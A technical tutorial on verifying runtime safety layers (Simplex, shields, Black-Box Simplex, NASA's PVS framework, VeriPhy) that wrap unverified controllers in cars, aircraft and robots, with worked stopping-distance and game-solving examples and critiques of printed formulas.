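# Verifying the safety layer around an untrusted controller: monitor correctness, timing, isolation and shared failures

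## What a runtime safety layer is and what its guarantee depends on

A runtime safety layer, also called runtime assurance, is a set of trusted components around a controller that nobody has verified. This *advanced controller*, often a neural network, runs the machine and usually runs it well. A *monitor* checks the machine's current state or the advanced controller's proposed action many times a second. When the check fails, a simpler *fallback controller* takes over. The layer is meant to keep the machine safe whatever the advanced controller does, so the argument for the machine's safety has to rest on the layer.

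The advanced controller can be a human pilot rather than software. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a student F-16 pilot who lost consciousness during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicted the crash, rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The pilot was the unverified controller, and the roll and pull-up was the fallback.

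### Why engineers wrap a controller instead of proving it safe

Commercial aviation calls a failure "extremely improbable" if its probability is about one in a billion flight hours, and requires evidence that aircraft are safe against any failure more likely than that. A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight, so test flying cannot supply that evidence. Proof might, and tools exist that prove properties of some neural networks. But Hobbs and colleagues judge that a rigorous guarantee is often impossible for these controllers because they are complex and they change. A retrained network would also need a new proof.

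Wrapping the advanced controller in a safety layer avoids both difficulties, because the layer is no harder to verify when the controller grows and its proof still holds when somebody replaces that controller. However, the layer adds hardware and software, which means more parts that can fail, more to certify and more for an attacker to target. The tutorial therefore advises against a safety layer where a simple controller would meet the requirements, or where engineers can verify the advanced controller exhaustively. It also warns that a layer does not remove the need for some confidence in the controller it wraps.

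### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind began as a response to manufacturers' fear of updating their software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a line manager who kept a proven process improvement out of a plant because the last attempt to change the control code had brought the whole process down. The standard protection was to run copies of a program on several computers and take a majority vote. This doesn't protect against a design error, because every copy contains it. It also creates what the paper calls the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the vote cancels the improvement, and if they upgrade a majority, the vote accepts the new version's output even when a bug makes it wrong.

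Sha and colleagues let the controllers differ. Two controllers may give different outputs as long as both meet the same requirements, so an old, dependable controller can back up a new one. In their demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless the controller keeps correcting it, while members of the audience put arbitrary bugs into the control software. The single computer protected only against application-level bugs. To handle hardware faults and attackers with administrator rights, they used three computers, two of which could vote to remove the third from control.

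Crenshaw (2008) describes the Simplex architecture as a way of combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other. Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan presented it to control engineers in 1998, and Sha generalised it in 2001 under the motto "using simplicity to control complexity".

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with two programs that sort a list, a slow one that has been proved correct and a fast one that has not. Each runs in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that isolates its software. The fast program can rearrange the items only through a verified routine that cannot add, delete or change any of them. A timer limits how long it may take, and a quick check confirms that its output is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the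 list. The result is therefore correct whatever the fast program does, and would be even if a person sorted the items by hand in its place.

Control is harder because there is often no way to tell whether a steering or braking command is correct. Sha's easier test is whether the fallback could still rescue the machine from the state that the command would put it in. The states from which the fallback can rescue the machine are called the *recoverable set*. This set is smaller than the set of states in which nothing bad has happened yet. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has hit nothing, but no driver can save it. The recoverable set also depends on the fallback, so weaker brakes shrink it.

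A Simplex system, then, has these parts:

- the *plant*, which is the physical machine under control
- the advanced controller, in charge under normal conditions and free of any proof obligation
- the fallback controller, which gives up performance for predictability and which engineers verify in advance
- the monitor and the switching logic, also verified in advance, which decide whose commands reach the plant.

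The switching logic has to look ahead because it runs only at intervals. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) gives the test for a system with several controllers. If the logic runs every *s* seconds, it may leave the current controllers in charge only if every state the plant can reach within *s* seconds is safe and every state it can reach after exactly *s* seconds is recoverable. Otherwise it must switch immediately, because the fallback may no longer be able to keep the plant safe by the next check.

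A monitor can check whether a state is recoverable in two ways. Engineers can compute the set of recoverable states beforehand and store it as a formula. This makes the check fast, but computing the set becomes intractable for complicated machines, and the result tends to leave out some safe states. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the fallback from the present state, as Auto GCAS does, which needs more onboard computing and depends on an accurate forecast. Designers must also decide when to return control to the untrusted controller. Some systems do so as soon as the danger condition clears, while others keep the fallback running until a separate release condition is met, such as a human operator's approval.

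The simple controller in this design is sometimes trusted because of long use rather than proof. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated controller written for that aircraft and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older Boeing 747. The secondary controller is trusted because of more than 25 years of use. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of flight that the secondary controller can handle.

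### Shields

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward signal, has a similar mechanism called a *shield*. A shield is a monitor that engineers compute from a formal model, and it blocks or replaces unsafe actions one at a time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two places to put it. The shield can sit before the learner and give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or sit after the learner and correct any unsafe action it chooses. Both arrangements protect the system during training as well as later use, which matters because the learner would otherwise have to take unsafe actions to learn that they are unsafe.

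The computation starts from a safety specification and a simplified model of the surroundings with finitely many states. The specification is written in temporal logic, a notation for what must always or never happen over time. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a valve that, once open, may not close again for three seconds. An algorithm uses the specification and the model to build a game between the system and its environment. At each turn the environment makes the worst move it can, the system replies, and the system loses if the play ever enters an unsafe state. The positions from which the system can always win correspond to the recoverable set in Simplex, and the winning strategy supplies the replacement actions. A car heading for a cliff therefore has to slow down long before the edge, when nothing looks abnormal.

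Besides keeping the system safe, a shield should interfere as little as possible. *Follow the STARs* (2025) uses a strict version of this requirement, in which the shield intervenes if and only if the system will otherwise surely violate its specification. Both properties are relative to the model. If the real environment can make a move that the model leaves out, the winning strategy doesn't define a response to it, so Alshiekh and colleagues require the model to allow at least everything the real environment can do.

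Both designs remain current. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for vehicles and drones that use foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as language models. The layer would correct single actions by shielding, and switch to a verified safe controller when something more serious goes wrong. The paper describes this as separating capability from authority, because the learned controller, however capable, keeps its authority over the machine only while the safety conditions hold. The proposal is a research agenda rather than a finished system, and it rests on the long-standing premise that complete verification of realistic learned systems is not feasible.

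### The seven conditions

The guarantee that such a layer offers is a conditional. Whatever the advanced controller does, the machine stays out of unsafe states, provided that:

1. the specification and the plant model are right;
2. sensor readings stay within their stated error;
3. the monitor code implements its condition;
4. the fallback keeps the system safe from every state in the recoverable set;
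5. detection, switching and actuation finish in time;
6. the advanced controller cannot alter, starve or bypass the layer;
7. no single fault disables both sides, the advanced controller and the layer that guards against it.

The *trusted base* is all the code, tools, hardware, settings and assumptions that must be correct for these conditions to hold. Hobbs and colleagues ask "who checks the checker?" and note that a second layer to check the first would itself need a third. The usual solutions are to keep the layer simple enough to verify or to prove it correct mathematically. A machine-checked proof of the pattern can establish that the conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the premises are true of a particular aircraft or car.

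Condition 1 covers two mistakes. The specification, which defines the unsafe states, may leave out something that matters. The *plant model*, the mathematical description of the machine and its surroundings that a proof uses, may also be wrong. Hobbs and colleagues concede that real systems rarely if ever follow their models precisely. A significant deviation voids the guarantee. One remedy is to add a disturbance of limited size to the model and prove safety for every disturbance within the limit. The guarantee then holds without an exact model, as long as the real system's deviation from the model stays within that limit.

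The same applies to sensors under condition 2, where the layer itself can cause harm. If a navigation unit failed, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and "pull up" into the ground. Its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" above "prevent collisions" and barred the system from starting an automatic recovery while a subsystem that supports it has failed.

Conditions 3 and 4 treat the program and the mathematics separately. Engineers derive a switching rule on paper, a programmer writes it as source code, and a compiler translates that code into the machine instructions that run. An error can enter at each step. *Translation validation* addresses the last step by proving that a particular compiler output matches its source, without proving the whole compiler correct. Condition 4 can fail even if the code is perfect, because the engineers may have made the recoverable set larger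 than their fallback can handle.

Condition 5 concerns *end-to-end latency*, the time from a physical change to the corrective action, including sensing, computing, communication and actuation. Bounding the computing time requires a *worst-case execution time*, an upper bound on how long a piece of code can run on given hardware. The longest observed time is not such a bound. Where several programs share a processor, the designer also needs *real-time scheduling*, a method of dividing processor time so that every task meets its deadline. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi used a rule that gives higher priority to tasks that run more often; it guarantees all deadlines if the total load stays below a threshold. Response-time analysis instead adds up the delays that other tasks can cause for each task. Both methods depend on correct bounds on execution times. Phan and colleagues prove that a small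 rover never collides with a stationary obstacle, but they assume that execution takes negligible time, so whoever builds the rover must still establish condition 5.

Condition 6 covers three ways to defeat a sound monitor from the outside. The advanced controller may overwrite the layer's memory, use up the processor time that the layer needs, or send commands to the actuators by another route. The common defence is a *partition*, a share of memory, processor time and devices that software outside it cannot access. A *hypervisor*, a program that runs several virtual machines on one physical computer, can enforce partitions. The 1995 design used simpler measures against all three threats. Each module ran in its own memory space, the operating system either counted the processor cycles that an untrusted program used or gave the safety program higher priority, and the untrusted program could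 communicate with the outside only through the safety program. Many systems also add a *watchdog timer*, a hardware counter that restarts the computer or triggers a safe action unless the software resets it at regular intervals. The timer detects a program that has stopped, but it can miss one that is running incorrectly, because that program may still reset it.

Programs separated only by software still share hardware, which condition 7 addresses. A *fault containment region* is a part of a system whose faults cannot spread outside it, though one fault may disable everything inside. Two programs in separate partitions of one chip usually share a power supply and a clock, so they are in the same region for power faults. A *common-cause failure* is the failure of two or more components from one shared cause. That cause may also be a shared design error, which separate hardware does not protect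 against.

Sha gives a shorter list of what needs verification: protection, timeliness and fault tolerance. These correspond roughly to conditions 6, 5 and 4.

### A car, a wall and four errors

Suppose a car approaches a wall at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h, and the fallback is full braking at 5 m/s². The distance it needs to stop is

v²/2a = 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m.

If the latency τ is 0.2 s, the car travels another vτ = 4 m before the brakes act. The monitor must therefore switch as soon as the distance *d* to the wall falls to

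d = v²/2a + vτ = 44 m.

Hobbs and colleagues derive the same curve, without the latency term, for a vehicle with a maximum deceleration of one unit. Its highest safe speed at distance *d* is √(2d).

The 44 m figure still assumes that the advanced controller holds the car's speed constant during the 0.2 s. If the car instead accelerates at 3 m/s², it is travelling at 20.6 m/s when the brakes act and needs about 46.5 m in all to stop. A layer that guarantees safety whatever the advanced controller does has to use the larger number. The table assumes constant speed for simplicity and introduces one error at a time.

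| Error | Monitor switches at | Car needs | Speed at the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 m | 44 m | 0 |
| Model: wet road, brakes give 4 m/s² | 44 m | 54 m | 8.9 m/s |
| Sensor: speed reads 19 m/s | 39.9 m | 44 m | 6.4 m/s |
| Code: v² stored in eight bits | 18.4 m | 44 m | 16 m/s |
| Delay: 0.5 s instead of 0.2 s | 44 m | 50 m | 7.7 m/s |

The code error is the worst because every test at speeds up to 15 m/s passes. The monitor stores the square of the speed in an eight-bit variable, which holds whole numbers up to 255. At 15 m/s the square is 225, which fits. At 20 m/s it is 400, which wraps round to 144, so the monitor calculates a stopping distance of 14.4 m instead of 40 m.

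Extra margin covers the other three. A designer who allows for braking of only 4 m/s², a speed reading 1 m/s too low and a delay of 0.5 s would set the switch at about 66 m, about 1.5 times the distance in the original rule. Extra margin doesn't reliably protect against the code error, because the faulty program would compute the margin too. It also doesn't help if the advanced controller has blocked the monitor from running, or if one electrical fault has disabled the brake computer along with everything else.

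Adding margin also causes the layer to intervene unnecessarily. For this reason, the designers of Auto GCAS measured when pilots felt a recovery should begin, and counted an automatic recovery as a nuisance unless it came within 1.5 seconds of the last possible moment. One pilot told researchers that a single false fly-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

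## Proving the pattern: NASA's framework, Black-Box Simplex and shields

The calculation for the car and the wall applies to one machine, but much of the reasoning behind it is the same for every machine with a monitor and a fallback. That common part needs proving only once, and each project then has to prove only what is particular to its own machine. Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA's Langley Research Center proved the common part for the Simplex architecture in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance* (2024). They used the Prototype Verification System (PVS), an interactive theorem prover in which a person guides the proof and the program checks every step.

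### One theorem for all Simplex systems

A proof about a controlled machine has to deal with software, which changes in discrete steps, and with motion, which is continuous. A *hybrid program* describes both by combining the assignments and tests of ordinary programs with differential equations for the motion. *Differential dynamic logic* is a set of rules for proving properties of hybrid programs. In its notation, [α]P means that every run of the program α ends in a state where P is true. *Embedding Differential Dynamic Logic in PVS* (2024) presents Plaidypvs, a version of this logic inside PVS. Plaidypvs can handle a component that is not fully defined, so it suits a system built around a neural network.

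Let α be the machine under the advanced controller, β the machine under the fallback, and M the condition that the monitor checks. The whole system is then

((?M; m(α)) ∪ (?¬M; β))*

The question mark is a test, the semicolon means "then", ∪ is a choice, and the star repeats everything any number of times. The advanced controller runs if M holds, and the fallback runs otherwise. The m in m(α) stands for monitoring. A real monitor takes samples, so m(α) behaves exactly as α does, except that it never runs for more than τ seconds without another check of M.

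To prove that a safety property S always holds, the designer chooses a linking condition G, which describes states from which the fallback can take over, and then proves three things:

1. At the start, S holds, and so does M or G.
2. From a safe state, every monitored run of the advanced controller ends in a safe state where M or G holds.
3. From every state where G holds, the fallback preserves S, however often it runs.

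Slagel and colleagues proved in PVS that these three obligations imply S for the whole system. G serves as the recoverable set, so the third obligation is condition 4 stated mathematically. The second is usually the difficult one, because G must still hold when the monitor detects that M is false, which may be almost τ seconds after M became false.

The advanced controller is only partly a black box here. Each example limits its speed or acceleration, since no fallback could protect a vehicle that can jump to any position. The definition of m(α) also bars α from using the variable t, which is the monitor's clock, because a controller that could reset this clock could postpone the next check forever. The proof needs only this rule about variable names, but on a real computer the equivalent protection must be built, which is condition 6.

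### Four vehicles

In the first example, a vehicle starts at rest and must not pass a point L metres ahead. The advanced controller may choose any acceleration up to A, and the fallback brakes at A. Slagel and colleagues choose as G the states in which the vehicle is in the first half of the stretch and moving at no more than √(AL). Braking from that speed takes v²/2A = L/2 metres, so the vehicle stops in time and the third obligation holds.

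For the second obligation, M has to leave room for one sampling interval at full acceleration. At position s and speed v, that means

s + vτ + Aτ²/2 ≤ L/2 and v + Aτ ≤ √(AL).

With L = 100 m, A = 4 m/s² and τ = 0.5 s, the vehicle must be travelling at no more than 20 m/s when the fallback takes over at the halfway point. The monitor must therefore switch if it samples a speed above 18 m/s, or a position beyond 40.5 m at 18 m/s. Slagel and colleagues report that they discovered the need for a limit on τ only while attempting the proof.

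The condition printed in their paper is different, and it can't be right because it subtracts a time from a speed. For L = 4 m and A = 4 m/s², the paper's formula for τ gives one second. After one second of full acceleration, the vehicle is at 2 m and moving at 4 m/s, and the printed M still holds. One second later it is at 8 m, twice the limit. A sound prover would not accept this, so the PVS files presumably contain a different condition. But a programmer who copied the printed one would write an unsafe monitor and believe a theorem supported it.

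Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, applied the theorem to three unmanned aircraft. In the first case, one aircraft follows another and must keep a minimum distance. The printed switching distance has a similar fault, because it shrinks as the time between checks, τ, grows, although less frequent checks require a larger distance.

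The second case, a head-on encounter, works out correctly. Two aircraft approach each other along the same line, as they might when delivering parcels between tall buildings, and the fallback moves one of them sideways. They must stay more than D apart, either along the line or across it. Moving D sideways at acceleration A takes √(2D/A) seconds, and meanwhile the aircraft close at up to twice their maximum speed V. The monitor must therefore switch at a separation of

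D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A)).

For D = 50 m, A = 4 m/s², V = 20 m/s and τ = 1 s, this is 50 + 40 × 6 = 290 m. Checking ten times a second instead of once would reduce it to 254 m.

In the third case, a fixed-wing aircraft has to stay inside a circular airspace. The advanced controller flies it within a smaller inner circle. When the aircraft leaves that circle, the fallback turns it anticlockwise until it faces the centre and then flies it straight back. The ring around the inner circle must be at least as wide as the distance covered in τ seconds plus the diameter of the widest turn. With speeds of up to 20 m/s along each axis, a turn rate of half a radian per second and τ = 0.5 s, that is about 127 m. The inner circle also needs a radius of more than 160 m, because an aircraft whose turning circle encloses the centre would never face it. The equations leave out wind, so the proof that 127 m is enough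 would not hold in a steady wind, which would make the aircraft drift as it turned.

These aircraft return control to the advanced controller once the danger has passed. This adds a fourth obligation, that M must hold whenever the fallback's own monitor releases control.

### The ASTM standard

The aviation industry has a standard for the same architecture, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), written by ASTM's committee on unmanned aircraft and usually called F3269. It describes an unassured "complex function", a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. These correspond respectively to the advanced controller, M, the choice in the hybrid program, and β. The standard also includes an input manager, which checks data before the monitor or the recovery function uses it. The NASA program has no such component because its monitor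 reads the true position and speed.

Under the F3269 standard, a designer must compute the system's *coverage*, the operating points at which some monitor can detect misbehaviour and some recovery function can keep the aircraft safe, and may use the system only at those points. Proving NASA's second and third obligations is one rigorous way to establish this coverage, but the standard doesn't require a proof and leaves the method to accepted engineering practice.

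F3269 also covers matters that the theorem assumes. Designers "shall" quantify every delay from sensor input to the end of the recovery and "shall" ensure that component failures are detected and handled, but they only "should" use partitioning. The standard does not cover the integration of hardware with software, which conditions 6 and 7 depend on heavily.

*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, describes the drafting of the standard's current edition and states that the safety layer needs the assurance level that the complex function would have needed by itself. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), written for NASA, goes further. It recommends that adding a safety layer should not reduce the assurance work on the function inside it. It also recommends that anything that disables that function must not disable the monitor or the fallback, which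 is close to condition 7.

### Black-Box Simplex: checking one plan at a time

The third NASA obligation can be very hard to meet. If the machine's equations and limits are linear, engineers have a standard way to compute a fallback and its recoverable set, but nonlinear machines have no such direct method. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the obligation. Its fallback may be an unverified neural network that is sometimes wrong, because the monitor checks one concrete plan at a time and keeps the last one that passed.

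A plan is a finite list of commands, the last of which repeats forever. It is *permanently safe* from a given state if following it keeps the machine within its limits at every later step, whatever disturbances the model allows. A car's plan might be to pull over and stop. At each control step:

1. The advanced controller proposes one command.
2. The fallback builds a plan that begins with this command and then heads for safety.
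3. The monitor predicts the result. If the plan is permanently safe, it replaces the stored plan. If it isn't, or if the prediction takes too long, the old plan stays.
4. The monitor sends the first command of the stored plan to the machine and removes it from the list, unless it is the only one left.

As long as the plans pass, the machine executes only the advanced controller's commands. When a plan fails, the machine carries out the rest of the last plan that passed. Control can return to the advanced controller as soon as a new plan passes.

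Under the safety theorem, the machine stays within its limits whatever either controller outputs, provided that it starts with a permanently safe plan and the monitor accepts only permanently safe plans. The proof is by induction. After the machine executes one command of a permanently safe plan, the rest of the plan is permanently safe from the new state, and the monitor can replace it only with another permanently safe plan. A monitor that rejected everything would also satisfy this theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second one. It guarantees that the advanced controller always keeps control if its commands are recoverable, the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan. Few real fallbacks will find a safe plan in every case where one exists.

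The design was tested on simulated robots that start on a circle and have to cross to the opposite side. Both controllers were deliberately made unreliable by cutting short the optimisation that computes their commands. In a run with seven robots, the fallback produced an unsafe plan at step 11, and the stored plan brought every robot to safety. With twelve robots, the monitor rejected ten plans, but all the robots reached their targets and stayed at least 1.724 units apart, above the required minimum of 1.7.

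The robots' monitor does not satisfy the second premise. It accepts a plan if the robots keep their distance while it runs and their straight-line paths do not cross afterwards. The second test is too weak. Suppose one robot is at (0, 0) and moves right at 1 unit per second, while another is at (5, 1) and moves up at 0.1 units per second. Their paths never cross, but after five seconds they are 1.5 units apart, which counts as a collision. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to a monitor with this test.

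The second study used a detailed simulation of F-16 aircraft flying towards the centre of a circle. The fallback came from neural networks that compress a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which was designed for two aircraft. In a test with three aircraft, the networks alone let two pass 175 feet apart, and anything under 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision. With the monitor set to a minimum separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. The monitor also interfered less than the networks alone when there was no danger. In a test with four aircraft, those under the networks alone made large detours and stayed at least 5,342 feet apart, while the monitored aircraft flew straighter and passed at 1,600 feet. Fifteen monitored aircraft formed something like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed, and stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

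A margin of half a foot is only as reliable as the simulation. The fallback no longer has to be trusted, but the *prediction model* and the code that computes with it now do, and the model has to be accurate while the machine is running. In the F-16 study, this code simulated each plan without allowing for wind or sensor error. If the model includes uncertainty, the monitor has to compute every state the machine might reach, which is called reachability analysis. Mehmood and colleagues did this for the seven robots in about two milliseconds on a laptop, but the robots' equations are linear, which makes the computation easier.

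Here a slow check can't cause a crash, because the machine follows the stored plan in the meantime, but it can keep the advanced controller from taking over. The F-16 simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, so predicting one minute of flight for fifteen aircraft in turn would take about 16 seconds. The aircraft need a new command every two seconds. Parallel processors would help. Only the simple part of the monitor that abandons the check and sends out the next stored command must never be late.

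Other researchers still verify the fallback in advance. In *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) prove that the fallback is safe from a set of states, then automatically generate switching logic that keeps the advanced controller in charge for as long as possible.

### Shields: solving a game in advance

Shield synthesis also generates the switching logic, by solving a safety game between the system and its surroundings. The shield's counterpart to the recoverable set is the *winning region*, the states from which the system can stay safe whatever its surroundings do.

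Suppose that a robot is moving towards the edge of a platform. Its state is the number of free cells in front of it, from 0 to 6, and its speed, from 0 to 3 cells per turn. Each turn it can lower its speed by one, keep it or raise it by one, and it then moves that many cells. The floor is slippery, so whenever the robot moves, it may slide one cell further. The robot chooses before it knows whether it will slide. (A shield whose observations arrive late has to solve a harder game.)

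The algorithm starts with all 28 states in which the robot is still on the platform. It then removes every state where every available action could take the robot out of the remaining set, and repeats this until nothing changes. The table gives the round in which each state is removed.

| Speed | 0 free cells | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | wins | wins | wins | wins | wins | wins | wins |
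| 1 | wins | wins | wins | wins | wins | wins | wins |
| 2 | round 1 | round 1 | wins | wins | wins | wins | wins |
| 3 | round 1 | round 1 | round 1 | round 2 | round 2 | wins | wins |

At speed 3 with four free cells, for example, the robot can brake to speed 2 and survive the turn. But if it slides, it is left at speed 2 with one free cell, a state that round 1 removed. Round 3 removes nothing, so the remaining 21 states are the winning region.

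The shield allows an action only if every possible result lies in this region. At speed 2 with six free cells, it blocks acceleration and allows the other two actions. With three free cells, it allows only braking.

The theorem follows because every state in the winning region has at least one allowed action, and no allowed action can lead out of the region. A robot that starts inside therefore never leaves, whatever its learned controller outputs. The shield blocks an action only if the surroundings might be able to force a fall after it.

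Safety now depends on the abstract model and the synthesis tool being correct. Suppose the floor can carry the robot two extra cells. At speed 2 with two free cells, a state that the table marks as winning, the robot brakes to speed 1, moves three cells and falls. Checking the algorithm would not reveal this error, because the algorithm correctly solved a game that doesn't match the real floor. A mistake in the tool is easier to find, because a short independent program can check that each of the 21 states has an action that stays inside, much as translation validation does for compiled code.

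The method's main limit is the size of the model. Two such robots have 784 joint states and five have about 17 million, so designers have to simplify it.

### Ruling out endless switching

A system can satisfy all of these safety theorems and still switch back and forth forever. For example, a car that keeps alternating between its planner and its brakes might avoid every collision but never reach its destination. NASA's framework has a rule for regaining M after a switch, but it can be used to prove only that some possible run regains M. Under F3269, designers "should" prevent frequent switching.

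Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, treat the problem mathematically. Their fallbacks build on responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of rules for automated cars that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017. One rule gives the distance that a car must keep from the car in front:

max(0, vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2c)

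Here v is the rear car's speed, ρ its response time, a its greatest acceleration during that time and b its braking rate. The front car's speed is w and its greatest braking rate is c. If the front car is stationary, the numbers from the car-and-wall example (20 m/s, 0.2 s, 3 m/s² and 5 m/s²) give the same 46.5 m.

Statements in their logic have five parts: if P holds at the start and an assumption A holds throughout, the program finishes, a guarantee G holds throughout, and Q holds at the end. "Finishes" is the part that endless switching would violate. Eberhart and colleagues give two ways to restore it:

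- A counter allows at most N interruptions of the fallback. After that, the fallback keeps control until it has finished.
- A timer gives the fallback control for at least ε seconds each time, and after a total time T nothing can interrupt it any more. With ε = 2 s and T = 60 s, the advanced controller can regain control at most 30 times.

Both measures restrict only the return to the advanced controller. They don't endanger safety, because a verified fallback can always stay in charge safely for longer. Delaying the switch to the fallback would not always be safe. However, a car that has used up its switches may have to complete a manoeuvre under its most cautious controller.

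The proof also requires the separate parts to terminate. Eberhart and colleagues don't apply it to their largest example, in which a car pulls over to the hard shoulder. The car's planner, whose behaviour is unknown, has two fallbacks. The first reaches the stopping place if the other cars hold a constant speed, and the second only avoids collisions, assuming nobody hits the car from behind. They prove everything about this combination except termination. Their simulations, which used a research planner from Mazda, had no collisions, and the car reached the shoulder whenever the other cars did not brake. In one run, a car in the next lane braked for two seconds, and the automated car dropped its plan to merge in front of another vehicle, waited, and merged behind that vehicle.

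### What each theorem assumes

| Condition | NASA framework | Black-Box Simplex | Shield | Driving logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Specification and model | assumed | assumed | assumed | assumed, including other drivers' behaviour |
| 2. Sensors | assumed exact | assumed, or bounded error in the model | assumed to give the right state | assumed exact |
| 3. Monitor code | assumed | assumed | assumed, along with the tool | assumed |
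| 4. Fallback | proved for the model | checked plan by plan | proved for the abstract model | proved for the model |
| 5. Timing | sampling interval included, other delays assumed away | late checks tolerated, timely replay assumed | one decision per turn assumed | response time in the distance rule, instant detection assumed |
| 6. Isolation | assumed | assumed | assumed | assumed |
| 7. No shared fault | assumed | assumed | assumed | assumed |

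Condition 4 is the only one that all four approaches establish, and each does so relative to a model whose validity depends on condition 1. The approaches share vocabulary but treat timing differently. NASA's proof allows the monitor to be up to τ seconds late. In the driving logic, the program stops at the instant its condition fails, so a designer who uses an ordinary sampled monitor has to add a margin for its delay separately.

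The mathematics doesn't include conditions 6 and 7, apart from NASA's rule about the clock variable. Mehmood and colleagues suggest putting the untrusted controllers on dedicated hardware so that they cannot crash an operating system that the monitor also needs. This is sensible, but their theorem doesn't assume it.

Condition 3 should be the easiest assumption to remove, because M is already an exact formula and whether a program computes it has a definite answer. People still make mistakes when they translate the theorem into a monitor by hand, as the faulty thresholds in the NASA papers and the robots' weak path test show. The VeriPhy project automated this translation, down to machine code.

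## From proof to machine code: the VeriPhy robot

VeriPhy is a chain of tools that turns a proved model of a machine into an executable safety layer, with a machine-checked proof for almost every step. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) tested it on a small wheeled robot that must not hit anything in front of it. The robot's monitor is little more than one inequality, so a reader can follow it from the mathematics to the machine code and see which mistakes each proof rules out.

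### A robot in a corridor

The model has three variables: the distance d to the nearest obstacle, the speed v, and a clock t that measures the time since the controller last ran. Its two constants are V, the robot's top speed, and ε, which, like τ in NASA's framework, is the longest time allowed between two runs of the controller.

In each cycle, the controller either drives or stops. It may drive only if d ≥ εV, and then it may choose any speed from 0 to V. It may always stop. It then resets the clock, and the robot moves for at most ε seconds while d shrinks at the rate v. As a hybrid program, this is

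ctrl = ((?d ≥ εV; v := ∗; ?0 ≤ v ≤ V) ∪ v := 0); t := 0

plant = {d′ = −v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ ε}

Here v := ∗ picks an arbitrary speed, which the next test accepts or rejects, and the condition after the & limits how long the motion may last. The safety formula is

d ≥ 0 ∧ V ≥ 0 ∧ ε ≥ 0 → [(ctrl; plant)∗] d ≥ 0

In words, a robot that has not yet hit anything never will. The proof is by induction on the number of cycles. Suppose d ≥ 0 at the start of a cycle. If the robot stops, d doesn't change. If it drives, it has at least εV of room and covers at most εV before the controller runs again. Either way, d ≥ 0 at the end of the cycle. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for differential dynamic logic, usually completes proofs of this size automatically once a person has supplied the invariants, which are the facts that every cycle preserves.

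The model is crude. It assumes that the robot stops instantly, that obstacles stand still, and that the controller has the exact distance. It also never lets the robot reverse, although the real motors can. The driving rule is cautious in that it uses the top speed V even when the controller chooses a lower speed, so a robot travelling at 10 cm/s has to stop as early as one travelling at 25 cm/s.

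### One monitor for the command and one for the world

The model allows many speeds, and an untrusted controller chooses one. The monitor checks whether the model allows that choice. ModelPlex, the part of KeYmaera X that generates monitors, derives this check from the model by proof.

Let v⁺ be the proposed speed, and d⁺ and t⁺ the distance and clock values after the controller has run. ModelPlex starts by asking whether some run of ctrl leads from the present values to the proposed ones. In the logic, ⟨α⟩P means that at least one run of α ends in a state where P is true, so the question is

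⟨ctrl⟩(d = d⁺ ∧ v = v⁺ ∧ t = t⁺ ∧ t ≤ ε)

A robot can't evaluate this directly, because it is a question about every path through a program. ModelPlex simplifies it in advance. The choice ∪ turns into "or", each test turns into a condition, and each assignment turns into an equation. The result is the *control monitor*:

((d ≥ εV ∧ 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V) ∨ v⁺ = 0) ∧ t⁺ = 0 ∧ d⁺ = d

together with the requirement that ε and V are not negative. The robot may drive at v⁺ only if it has room for a full cycle at top speed and v⁺ is within range; otherwise it must stop. The last two conditions require the clock to restart and bar the controller from altering the distance reading. NASA's proof gets similar protection for its clock from a rule about variable names.

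If a command fails the test, it never reaches the motors, and the fallback sets the speed to zero instead. Bohrer and colleagues require a proof that the fallback's command passes the control monitor from every state that satisfies the invariant, so there is always a safe command to send.

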